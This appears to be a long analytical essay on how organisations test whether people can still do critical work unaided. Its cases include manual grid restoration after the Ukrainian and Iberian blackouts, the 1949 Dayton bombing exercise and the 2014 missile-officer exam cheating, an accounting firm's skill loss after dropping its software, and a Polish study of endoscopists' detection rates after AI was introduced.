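The distributors couldn't use their control systems, which were still infected. SANS reported in January 2016 that field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours.

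Several conditions made manual restoration possible. The wider Ukrainian grid was still running, so crews could reconnect customers without restarting a power station. The attackers had opened the breakers but not wrecked them, so crews could still close them by hand. Kyivoblenergo had 30 substations to deal with, a manageable number, and the distributors had enough people to send. SANS praised the operators but warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

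The companies took three to six hours to restore power. They then had to keep running the grid without trustworthy computers, and CCDCOE notes that they continued to operate under constraints. The quick recovery is good evidence that the crews could operate switches by hand, but much weaker evidence about how long they could have kept doing so, particularly if a storm had brought down lines in the same week.

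### What US companies said they could do

The attack was one reason for a joint study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. Their earlier review of restoration plans (FERC, 2016) had left open how losing the control computers would affect a restart. FERC (2017) reported how eight companies and other bodies with major responsibilities for the grid answered questions about a widespread blackout that coincided with a loss of the control computers. All eight were volunteers, and the study team picked them partly for their competence and their experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters.

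All eight participants said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly. Their black-start generators, and the generators started next, don't need the control centre's computers to start. Power station staff can watch the grid's frequency on their own instruments and report it by phone. Later stages would be harder, because the control centre would have to coordinate the substation crew and the power station entirely by talking to them whenever it reconnected a block of customers. Some participants might choose to leave their islands separate for longer, so that a repeat attack would black out a smaller area.

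Participants said they had enough people, but only if staff worked outside their normal jobs. Workers who usually maintain or build power lines would go to substations to take readings. One participant had recently run training without the control computers and decided, based on feedback, to give these workers regular refreshers. This finding revealed a gap in skill and is the closest in the review to a test result.

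In the control room, extra staff would type the readings into spreadsheets. Others, known as "pinners", would stick coloured pins into a paper diagram to show which lines were live. Field crews would work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. Most substations have heating and perhaps a cot or two, but no food, water or toilet for a long stay. FERC pointed out that nearby hotels might also be without power.

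The companies' backup phones also had weaknesses. Mobile networks would probably be overloaded, and satellite phones have a delay that makes conversation awkward and might run short of capacity if everyone used them at once. Only some participants had staff practise restoration with the backup phones rather than just check that the phones worked. In this scenario, voice calls would carry nearly all the information, and the failure that disabled the computers might well disable the phones too, because a broken communications link is one way a control centre loses its readings. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021.

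Substation batteries could run out before the grid was restored. They typically last at least eight hours, but all the participants thought restoring the whole system might take more than a day, even with the computers working. Some had installed generators at the substations they would need first. One noted that a priority fuel contract is not enough unless the supplier can pump fuel and open the garage doors for its delivery trucks during a blackout.

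The conclusion that all eight participants could restore the grid without control computers is weaker than it sounds, because the study team read documents, visited sites and asked questions but did not stage a failure. The study resembles a well-informed tabletop exercise, and its participants were probably better prepared than average. The claim about staff numbers is the most doubtful, because the hospital laboratory in the 2016 ransomware attack had also held drills and was still overwhelmed by the manual work.

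### Testing the generators and drilling the people

NERC's standards require physical tests of black-start generators. Under the version in force when FERC published the 2017 review, each unit had to show at least once every three calendar years that it could start without help from the grid and energise a dead busbar, the metal conductor in a substation to which the lines connect.

The requirements for people were looser. The coordinators who oversee each region had to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year, so they could comply without anyone touching real equipment. Field crews whose restoration tasks fell outside their normal work had to have at least two hours of training every two years. That is not much practice for a job that a crew may do once in a career, although closing a breaker is simpler than running a reactor and shouldn't require the 40 supervised hours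 that a lapsed reactor operator needs.

The industry's biggest exercise is GridEx, which E-ISAC runs every two years. Utilities across North America respond to an invented cyber and physical attack while the real grid runs as normal. Organisers send them messages about the damage, and staff work out what to do and whom to call. Executives and officials discuss the policy questions separately.

Because GridEx is a simulation, it can include an attack on half a continent. It is a reasonable way to find out whether companies know whom to call and whether their plans contradict each other. But if a participant announces that a crew has restored a substation, the exercise continues as though that were true. It doesn't test whether the crew could have got through traffic to the substation, or whether the black-start unit would have kept running once it began supplying customers.

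A control centre could learn more without putting anyone's supply at risk. For one shift, a second team could track part of the grid without the screens, using pins, spreadsheets and phone calls from crews at the substations. The crews should include some of the construction workers on the call-out list. The real control system would still be running, so the organisers could compare the paper diagram with the true state of the grid every hour and count the mistakes. They could also record how long each crew took to arrive.

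### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe event on the European grid in over 20 years. Voltage rose too high, and generators disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage up further.

Manual control was too slow to stop the blackout. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils, and in Spain they do this by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators could not add the rest in time. The grid collapsed less than a minute after the first major loss of generation, so more practice at switching would hardly have helped. Skilled people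 were useful only afterwards, in restoring power.

In June 2025, the Spanish government's investigating committee published an hour-by-hour record of the restart. The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives the start times of Portugal's black-start plants. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, summarises the findings in ENTSO-E's factual report on when each country's transmission grid was fully restored, and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), gives the same time for Spain.

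| Time since the collapse | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | Power arrives in the Basque Country from France | Spanish government |
| 34 minutes | First Spanish customers reconnected, 31 MW at Irún | Spanish government |
| 2 hours 41 minutes | First thermal power station joins in Spain | Spanish government |
| 3 hours 38 minutes | First black-start plant running in Portugal | *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* |
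| 4 hours 53 minutes | Second black-start plant running in Portugal | *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* |
| 6 hours | Power reaches Portugal from Spain | Spanish government |
| About 10 hours | Nearly half of Spanish demand restored | Spanish government |
| Nearly 12 hours | Portugal's transmission grid restored | Power Peak Digest |
| 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid restored | Red Eléctrica |
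| 18½ hours | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | Spanish government |

Spain's restoration plans depended on the links to France and Morocco and on hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power (black-start). The Spanish committee found that several plants required to black-start could not do so stably, and joined the grid only after power had reached them from elsewhere. This slowed the rebuilding of the network's backbone. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a German news report on ENTSO-E's final report, also mentions black-start units that sometimes failed.

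Other hydroelectric stations worked, and engineers used them to build islands in the Duero valley, Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria. But the three main islands in the recovery all had outside help, two from France and one from Morocco. The southern one collapsed at 14:34, when the supply from Morocco cut out, and engineers had to start it again. If France had also lost power, the failed plants would have mattered much more.

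Portugal had two black-start plants, a gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro and a hydroelectric one at Castelo de Bode, and both eventually worked. REN (2025), Portugal's grid operator, said on the day that Tapada do Outeiro had allowed it to restore power to parts of Greater Porto. Lusa (2025), the news agency, reported that some starts had also failed and that engineers had to rebuild some islands. By 10 p.m. REN had power at 85 of its 89 substations and switching sites (*Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m*, 2025). That was a good recovery, but the first plant took more than three and a half hours to start, and Portugal had only one other to fall back on.

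The Spanish committee wrote that the restoration plans relied on information that plant owners and the grid operator had exchanged about the plants' black-start ability. The passages on individual plants are redacted in the public version of its report, so outsiders can't tell whether the plants that failed in the blackout had passed a recent test, failed one or never taken one. These cases call for different remedies, because a pass would suggest that the test was weak, while the lack of a recent test would suggest a weak rule or poor enforcement.

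The committee wrote that the plants could not provide the service *stably*, which suggests that the problem was more than a failure to start. A generator may start on its own and energise a busbar, which is all the American test requires, and then trip when operators connect the first few thousand homes. To find this fault, a test would have to run the unit for some hours on a real or simulated load that changes in steps.

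Several Spanish distributors also had to send crews to substations that they could not operate remotely, even after the voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. The crews sometimes had trouble contacting the control centres. The delays were worse in thinly populated areas, where a crew has to visit more substations, further apart, to restore the same amount of demand. Flat batteries may partly explain the loss of remote control, since FERC had considered a scenario in which a slow restart drains the backup power of the devices that link substations to the control centre. The distributors needed this manual switching even though the blackout had not begun with a cyberattack.

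Paulo Carmona, the head of Portugal's energy directorate, told AMAN Alliance that the blackout had "served as a very important test", including of whether black starts worked. AMAN Alliance also reported that the Portuguese regulator had ordered REN to contract two more black-start plants from January 2026. Having more plants makes it less likely that all of them will fail, though it helps less if they share a fault that nobody has tested for.

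ENTSO-E's panel made recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, they include mandatory black-start tests every three years and after any significant change to a plant's protection systems or voltage regulator. The second condition is more useful because a new voltage regulator can change how a generator behaves when it supplies a small, fluctuating load on its own. Under a three-year rule alone, the plant might run for two years or more before anyone tested a black start with the new regulator.

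## Nuclear forces in the 1949 Dayton exercise and the 2014 exam scandal

In the United States, a black-start test can end before the generator has supplied a single customer, so it is easier than the real job. In 1948, practice bombing by Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that would have carried atomic bombs to the Soviet Union, was also easier than the real job. Sixty-five years later, the Air Force discovered that dozens of the officers who control its nuclear missiles had been sharing exam answers. Neither group had lost a skill to automation, but in both cases routine scores gave commanders a poor idea of how well people could do some of the most dangerous work in the country.

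### The mock attack on Dayton

When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, the US military chiefs asked General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, how ready his bombers were, and he seemed not to know. According to *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger 2014), the Air Force then sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to inspect the command, and he reported that its personnel lacked experience in their main mission. In October Lieutenant General Curtis LeMay, who had run the B-29 bombing campaign against Japan, replaced Kenney.

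SAC was short of people. Kenney's deputy had tried to fill the gaps by training everyone for several jobs, so pilots did the work of navigators and bombardiers. Deaile (2015), in *The SAC Mentality*, adds that crews didn't drop all their practice bombs and that their training emphasised aiming by sight, which doesn't work through cloud.

Accounts of the practice scores differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century* says they looked good, but only because crews bombed from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, well below combat altitude. Their targets were easy to find and often carried reflectors that showed up clearly on radar. Deaile writes that bombs were landing further and further from their targets, and that by April 1948 this worried the head of the Air Force. Both could be true if Washington saw a decline that the crews didn't notice. LeMay recalled that "everybody thought they were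 doing fine".

Figures for these scores are scarce. The popular history site Weapons and Warfare describes a competition, held before the Berlin airlift, in which each crew dropped six bombs from 25,000 feet, three by sight and three by radar. Average errors ranged from just over 1,000 feet to almost 3,000.

In January 1949 LeMay ordered every bomber that could fly to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, the site of the Wright Field air base. According to the popular site History on the Net, he told his operations chief, "Have 'em attack Wright. The whole damn command. By radar." Crews had to attack at night from 30,000 feet and aim at factories and military sites that had no reflectors. The Air Force had only pre-war photographs of Soviet cities, so LeMay gave his crews photographs of Dayton from 1938. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the blog post *Bombing Dayton Ohio* (Capitalist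 Imperialist Pig, 2017), adds that there were thunderstorms in the area.

LeMay later said that not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed. SAC's official history, which Meilinger cites, gives a slightly better result. One group scheduled 15 of the new B-36 bombers. Six turned back or never took off, and three more reached the target but couldn't make a simulated drop because their radar had failed, so at most six did. Other groups had similar results. The average miss was two miles, or 10,900 feet according to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, roughly four to ten times the errors in the earlier competition. At that distance, a Hiroshima-type atomic bomb would probably have left a factory standing.

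The exercise is good evidence that SAC could not have done its job that winter, but weak evidence about why. LeMay changed the height, the aiming method, the target, the time of day and the number of aircraft all at once, and then the weather turned bad. Much of the failure was mechanical. To learn how much each condition mattered, he would have had to add them one at a time. But LeMay said that his first task was to convince his crews that they weren't doing fine, and a single disastrous exercise was a much quicker way to do that.

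### What LeMay changed

LeMay banned the reflectors. He also had staff keep changing the targets, altitudes and directions of approach so that crews couldn't raise their scores by learning the route. Crews practised against American cities, where ground stations tracked each bomber by radar and worked out where its imaginary bomb would have landed.

SAC flew 888 of these radar-scored runs in 1946 and 43,722 in 1950. Meilinger credits LeMay with the increase, but crews had already flown more than 12,000 in 1948, and Kenney was in charge for most of that year. The change in conditions is more clearly LeMay's contribution. In June 1949 he also opened a school for crews chosen by each wing, who then taught the other crews back home. After eight courses, bombing scores had improved by more than 50%.

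An undated Time article describes a later SAC bombing competition in which a miss of less than half a mile, in changing winds, counted as a bad run. The standard had plainly risen since Dayton, though competition crews are not a fair comparison with the whole command that flew there. On a run where the crew had to aim without looking, an umpire on board enforced the rule by taping a coin over the eyepiece of the optical sight.

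SAC introduced readiness tests in early 1948, before LeMay arrived, but he turned them into the operational readiness inspections that crews came to dread. A team flew into a base unannounced and told the commander to carry out the war plan as if war had broken out. The inspectors assessed flying and radar bombing, how many aircraft were fit to fly, and whether the wing could keep up a maximum effort for several days. Few of the tests described so far have measured endurance.

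From late 1956 SAC also kept some bombers on constant alert. When the klaxon sounded, crews ran to their aircraft without knowing whether the order was real. Sometimes they learned it was an exercise while still starting the engines. At other times they took off, refuelled in the air and headed for their targets on the other side of the world before being recalled.

### The missile officers' exams

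Launch officers spend 24-hour shifts in underground control centres, ready to fire nuclear missiles. Each month they had to complete a simulator session and take three written tests of about 30 questions each, on subjects including launch codes and emergency war orders. The pass mark was 90%, so an officer could get three answers wrong and still pass.

In 2013 investigators looking into drug use found test answers on the phones of officers from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of three missile bases. The Air Force announced in January 2014 that 34 officers were involved. By late March, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), it had investigated 100 officers and cleared nine. Malmstrom had only about 200 launch officers. The formal inquiry covered 88 of the cases and upheld 79. Some of these officers had cheated many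 times, some had cheated once, and others had known about the cheating and said nothing. Four officers were at the centre of the ring, and there were signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

The Air Force removed nine of the base's commanders and senior officers, and the colonel in overall charge resigned. None of the nine had cheated, but the Air Force held that they should have known what their crews were doing.

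None of the Air Force's own checks caught the cheating. A review in April 2013 called the nuclear force "thoroughly professional", according to PBS. In August Malmstrom failed an inspection because its security guards did badly in a live exercise. Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014) reports that the guards were unfamiliar with complex scenarios. LeMay had found more or less the same problem in his bomber crews. Inspectors returned in October and found no errors, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force. That may have been fair for what they examined, but officers were still sharing exam answers at the time.

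The exam scores did not reveal the alleged cheating either. KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*, based on records the Associated Press obtained, says that scores in the summer of 2013, when dozens of officers were allegedly cheating, were among the lowest of the year. The Air Force pointed out that the tests differed from month to month.

### Why officers cheated on a test they could pass

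After discovering the cheating, the Air Force made its whole missile force retake the exam at short notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers took it and 95.6% passed, about the usual rate. The 21 who failed could retrain and try again. The high pass rate fits the view of Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, that the officers "didn't cheat to pass". They cheated because commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and a score of 95% felt like a failure.

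The retest's result was a pass rate, which would be the same whether officers scored 91% or 100%, so it doesn't prove that cheating had no effect on their knowledge. A written exam also couldn't show whether two tired people would handle a real launch order correctly.

Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, explains why the scores came to matter so much. Nothing visible happens when a shift goes well, so commanders have little except mistakes to compare officers by, and exam scores were an easy substitute. The inquiry found that crews thought the exams had little to do with their work. It also found that high scores helped them get office jobs, which meant the exams were helping to move the people who seemed best at crew work out of it.

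The inquiry also criticised senior leaders for wanting a "zero defect" culture, which it called "unrealistic and unobtainable". Officers had come to believe that admitting a weakness would harm them, and commanders treated training sessions as further tests. Instructors told some trainees to expect help with exams when they reached their bases. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* describes a survey in which 60.2% of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour.

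Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the four central officers. Fujii-Takamoto finds this hard to reconcile with the other 85 cases, and blames about 25 years of neglect after the Cold War. Reporters at the briefing doubted that the problem was confined to one base. The Air Force had asked crews at the other two bases whether they knew of any cheating, but it searched phones only where its evidence led. Crews at all three bases had similar attitudes to the exams, so the pressure to cheat probably wasn't unique to Malmstrom, even if this ring was.

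### When a score decides a career

The Air Force's main remedy was to make the monthly test pass or fail and stop keeping scores. Wilson also wanted to copy the system used for aircrew. Each officer would have a full evaluation on a 17-month cycle, with an open-book test, a closed-book test, a simulator session and an inspector watching a real shift. Crews would also memorize a short set of emergency steps and get a published list of questions on the important points, so sharing those questions would no longer be cheating.

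A reporter objected that nobody can observe a missile launch in the field. Wilson replied that officers make plenty of other decisions on an ordinary shift, and that the simulator could cover emergencies.

LeMay let test results affect careers, and SAC seems to have improved, so Malmstrom alone doesn't show that a test should never do so. From December 1949 he could promote members of the best crews on the spot, and crews that won bombing competitions also got promotions. If one member failed a check flight, the whole crew lost its promotions. That must have given crew members a strong reason to cover for one another, as Malmstrom's officers did.

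Bombing scores were harder to fake than missile exam scores, because a ground station measured the miss and the target kept changing. The scored task was also close to the crew's real job. A crew could always get nearer to the target, whereas many missile officers could score 100%, so a single mistake stood out. These differences may explain why rewards did less damage in SAC. Meilinger admires LeMay, though, and his not mentioning cheating in SAC doesn't prove there was none.

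Pass-or-fail grading hides gradual decline here, as it does in airline pilots' checks. The Air Force could have kept the detailed scores for trainers and withheld them from the people who decide promotions. Crews would have had to believe that the scores stayed private, which may have been difficult in a force where people already feared that any error could end a career.

### The case against surprise

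SAC's unannounced exercises were dangerous. Aircrew hurried to get nuclear-armed bombers ready to fly, which raised the risk of an accident. If a large group of bombers had headed for the Soviet Union, Soviet commanders might also have mistaken the exercise for an attack.

The drills were also expensive and tiring. By 1957 SAC was receiving a third of the Air Force's budget, though most of that presumably paid for things it would have needed without the drills. In notes titled *SAC Briefing 18 MAR 1954*, a visitor guessed that crews spent about three-quarters of their time in the air, which can't have been literally true but suggests how hard they worked. Meilinger writes that people in SAC sometimes grew resentful and weary of the constant demand for perfection and instant response. The Malmstrom inquiry also complained of "unrelenting" testing, and simply adding surprise inspections there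 could have made officers even keener to hide their mistakes.

Another objection is that people who live through hundreds of false alarms may assume that the next one is false too. SAC tried to prevent this by not telling crews which alarms were exercises. Crews could still guess that an alarm was an exercise, and they would have been right every time. An organisation whose staff meet real emergencies more often could reserve a code word for the real ones, but its drills would then be less convincing.

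Whether surprise is worth the trouble depends on what the testers want to know. A wing that expects inspectors on Monday will spend the weekend repairing aircraft and calling its best people back from leave, so inspectors who announce their visit can't learn how many bombers are normally ready. Google's unannounced shutdowns likewise tested whoever happened to be at work. But testers can find out whether a crew can hit an unfamiliar target by radar just by changing the target. Although crews on the radar-scored runs knew they were being scored, their scores were still useful because they couldn't learn the route in advance.

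The Dayton exercise doesn't show how much surprise alone affects performance. LeMay gave little warning, but his crews still had time for a briefing, and the height, the darkness and the missing reflectors could explain the poor results on their own. The stall experiment with airline pilots, in which most followed fewer steps when they weren't expecting the emergency, is better evidence. An air force could test the effect on whole units by holding identical inspections at two randomly chosen groups of bases, giving one a week's notice and the other none. If both groups did equally well, it could announce its inspections and spare everyone the strain of surprise ones.

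## Accountants and endoscopists after a tool was taken away

Most offices and clinics never hold inspections like those an air force can order to find out what its crews can do, so evidence of what their staff can do unaided tends to turn up by accident, when someone removes a tool for another reason. A Finnish accounting firm dropped a piece of software in 2015 to simplify its computer systems, and its accountants then struggled to do the work without it. In Poland, a research trial repeatedly switched an AI system on and off at four medical centres, and the endoscopists did worse on the days without AI than they had before it was introduced.

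### Seven years of automatic depreciation

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the accounting firm through interviews for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). They later did more interviews, and their 2023 paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, gives the fuller account. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books for other companies.

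Part of that job is accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, vehicles and machines. These lose value, so accountants spread their cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return. Accountants have to track the difference from year to year, because a mismatch that has built up for a long time is hard to trace. The law and the tax agency's guidance offer little practical help, so people learn mostly by doing the work.

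The software did nearly all of the work. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and which depreciation method to use, and the software calculated the figures for both the accounts and the tax return. It printed a report laid out like the tax agency's form. When the law changed, the supplier updated the software. It also supplied answers to questions the agency was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled pasting them straight into her replies. It seems to have been rule-based software, not AI that learns from examples.

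The firm used the tool from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 article, or for more than a decade, according to the 2018 paper. Managers then replaced both the tool and the main accounting system with a single system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

Some of them no longer knew how to calculate and report depreciation by hand. The accountants had also lost track of what the job involved, and didn't realise that somebody now had to allocate the difference between the two sets of depreciation figures, a task the old software had done. While the firm was planning the new system, people had talked about leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be this allocation. The firm discovered the mistake when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. One accountant remembered that it took a year to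 notice. The firm needed consultants from the old software's supplier to reconstruct the figures, and an accountant said it would otherwise have faced sanctions.

A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this, because staff would have described the job as they knew it, without the missing step. A parallel run could have caught it. Before the firm switched the software off, one accountant could have worked out a client's figures in a spreadsheet and compared them with the software's report. A skipped step would have shown up as a difference between the two.

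Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. By 2016 one of them had been there for eight years, so a manager who judged by length of service would have considered her experienced.

### Why the managers missed it

For seven years the managers saw no sign of trouble. The software's reports were correct, the tax agency had fewer questions than before, and the accountants had more time for other work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe complacency among both accountants and managers. The accountants stopped checking because the software was always right, and the managers stopped worrying because the unit was doing well.

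The firm's one precaution was to appoint an accountant as the software's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on what they had learned. The other accountants could skip the outside courses and were never tested. One admitted that she often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the rules were already built into the software. The accountants could press a key to see an explanation of the software's calculations, but they rarely did. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking most of the remaining expertise.

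The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised at how little her staff knew. When she asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. The firm's managers could have asked the same question at any time while the software was in use. Having staff explain one figure a month would have taken very little time, and these accountants were legally responsible for the figures.

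### How long it took to rebuild the skill

The accountants could still open the old software to look at past clients' records, and they used those records to work out how the software had reached its results. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses, which it made compulsory. The accountants also wrote their own manuals. One accountant, who had mainly done basic bookkeeping, began spending most of her time on fixed assets.

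By mid-2017, one and a half to two and a half years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The researchers don't say when, or whether, they returned to their 2008 level. The evidence also comes from people's memories. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss first-hand, and nobody tested them before, during or after it.

The firm had dropped the software by choice, and it could still buy advice from the supplier and read its old records. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, the firm would have had the same gap in its skills and much less to learn from.

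The firm was not necessarily wrong to buy the software. The time saved over seven years may well have been worth more than the two bad years, though nobody has added up either. The accounting manager valued the recovered knowledge but thought his firm's profit margins were too thin for so much manual work. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency. The firm later tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, this time spreading the knowledge across the team.

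Other evidence on recovery is scarce. *AI Debris* cites Amazon, which dropped an experimental tool for scoring job applicants after failing to remove its bias against women. No independent account describes how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, or whether the tool had changed their judgement. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates how long training takes to restore the ability to check work unaided. The accounting firm's figure of about two years is one of the few available, and it is rough.

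### What happened to the endoscopists

When the accountants made a mistake, the tax agency eventually wrote to ask about it, but nothing similar alerts a doctor who misses a growth in the bowel. The patient goes home reassured, and any cancer may not appear for years, so a clinic has to count the growths its doctors find to notice a decline.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of cancer.

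*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) drew on a trial already under way. In late 2021 four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date determined whether patients were examined with AI, and the system switched on or off automatically. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to let doctors get used to it, and counted only doctors who worked in both periods. These 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

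| | Before AI | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer | 6 | 8 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |
| All examinations counted, with or without AI | 795 | 1,382 |

Except for the last row, the figures in the right-hand column describe only examinations without AI. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for differences between the patients gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one. For a patient with a 28.4% chance before AI, this would mean about 21.5% afterwards. The adjustment made the fall slightly larger, probably because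 the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

The rate of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to turn into cancer, didn't fall. This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could easily have missed a real change. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

### Objections and replies

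The study's obvious weakness is its before-and-after design. It had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. All four centres installed the system within three weeks of each other, so a seasonal effect would have affected them all at the same point in the study. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations.

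Adjusting for age and sex only partly corrects for differences in patient mix. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 35% of cases before AI and 40% afterwards, so if doctors had begun referring healthier people, the researchers could not have fully corrected for it.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The 19 doctors did 795 of the examinations counted before AI arrived and 1,382 of those counted afterwards, an increase of 74%, even though the later figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre. These counts cover only eligible patients, so they only roughly show how busy the doctors were. But a doctor with many more patients may be tired or hurried, and the adjustment didn't include workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming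 AI alone.

The doctors' expectations may also have affected the results. They could see whether the AI was on, and a doctor who believes it finds more growths may look less carefully on a day without it. But the researchers collected the data from medical records afterwards, so the doctors were presumably not trying to influence the comparison.

In December 2025 the journal published letters about the study and a reply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may have shifted their attention rather than simply lost skill. With AI pointing out growths, they might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining or telling harmless growths from dangerous ones. This is possible, but the study didn't measure either kind of effort, and the results it did measure showed no clear improvement to offset the fall.

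Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the loss could be greater for these, because they take more mental effort to spot. They also agreed with Kyle Lam, who wrote a third letter, that the effect on less experienced doctors matters and that evidence about it is scarce. They called their work "hypothesis-generating", which is fair, and asked for properly designed trials.

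Their reply also repeated the point that trials may overstate the benefit of AI. Across 20 pooled randomised trials, the detection rate was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI than without it. If using AI makes doctors worse on their unaided cases, the comparison group's detection rate is lower than it would have been before AI, and the benefit looks too big. A 6-point fall in that group would leave a real gain of only about 2 points. This estimate holds only if the Polish result is genuine and the doctors in the trials had similar exposure to AI, and neither is certain.

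### Findings that point the other way

Other research is more encouraging. An editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's result a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), also in Poland, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

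These findings don't necessarily contradict the Polish centres' result. A beginner may learn what adenomas look like from a system that keeps pointing them out, while a doctor with 27 years' experience already knows and may only become less watchful. The accounting firm's newer staff, by contrast, learned little from their software, perhaps because it gave them a finished report and they rarely looked at how the software produced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

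### A drill that lasted three months

The Polish trial worked much like an AI-off drill, in which staff do real or realistic work without the AI. In some respects it was better than most drills in hospitals or power companies. It tested every doctor who worked in both periods, not a chosen team. The AI's availability depended on the date, so doctors couldn't save easy patients for the days without it. The same doctors' results from before the AI arrived provided a clear standard for comparison. The trial was also safer than making a ward work on paper, because a colonoscopy without AI is still normal care.

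The study also lasted long enough to produce a result. Doctors averaged only 34 unaided examinations each after AI arrived, too few to judge any one doctor. Detecting a fall of this size across a group takes hundreds of cases, so a clinic that switched off its AI for one afternoon would have learned almost nothing.

The study was a weak test of a long outage, though, because days with AI were mixed in with days without it, so the doctors probably never had to work without AI for long. Nobody knows whether their detection rate would have recovered or kept falling after a month without AI.

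After AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, which is also a reason to doubt that they had lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Very experienced people don't usually forget a skill within three months while using it that often. A change in attention, less effort or a heavier workload seems more likely. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, a doctor could miss growths that he would have recognised at once if he had looked at them.

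To separate lost skill from lower effort, the researchers would first have had to rule out the effects of the winter and the workload. They could have introduced AI at the centres in random order, several months apart, and recorded how many patients each doctor saw per day. They could then have compared the centres using AI with those still waiting for it.

They would also have needed some measure of effort, such as how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which they don't list. The other half of the answer could come from a test that gives doctors a reason to try hard. They could watch recorded examinations before AI arrived and different ones of equal difficulty three months later, knowing they would be scored on both missed growths and false alarms. If they did as well as before on the recordings but found less in their patients, they would still have the skill, and the problem would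 be effort or working conditions. If they did worse on both, they would probably have lost skill. Recordings can't test how well a doctor moves the camera, so this would cover only the ability to spot growths.

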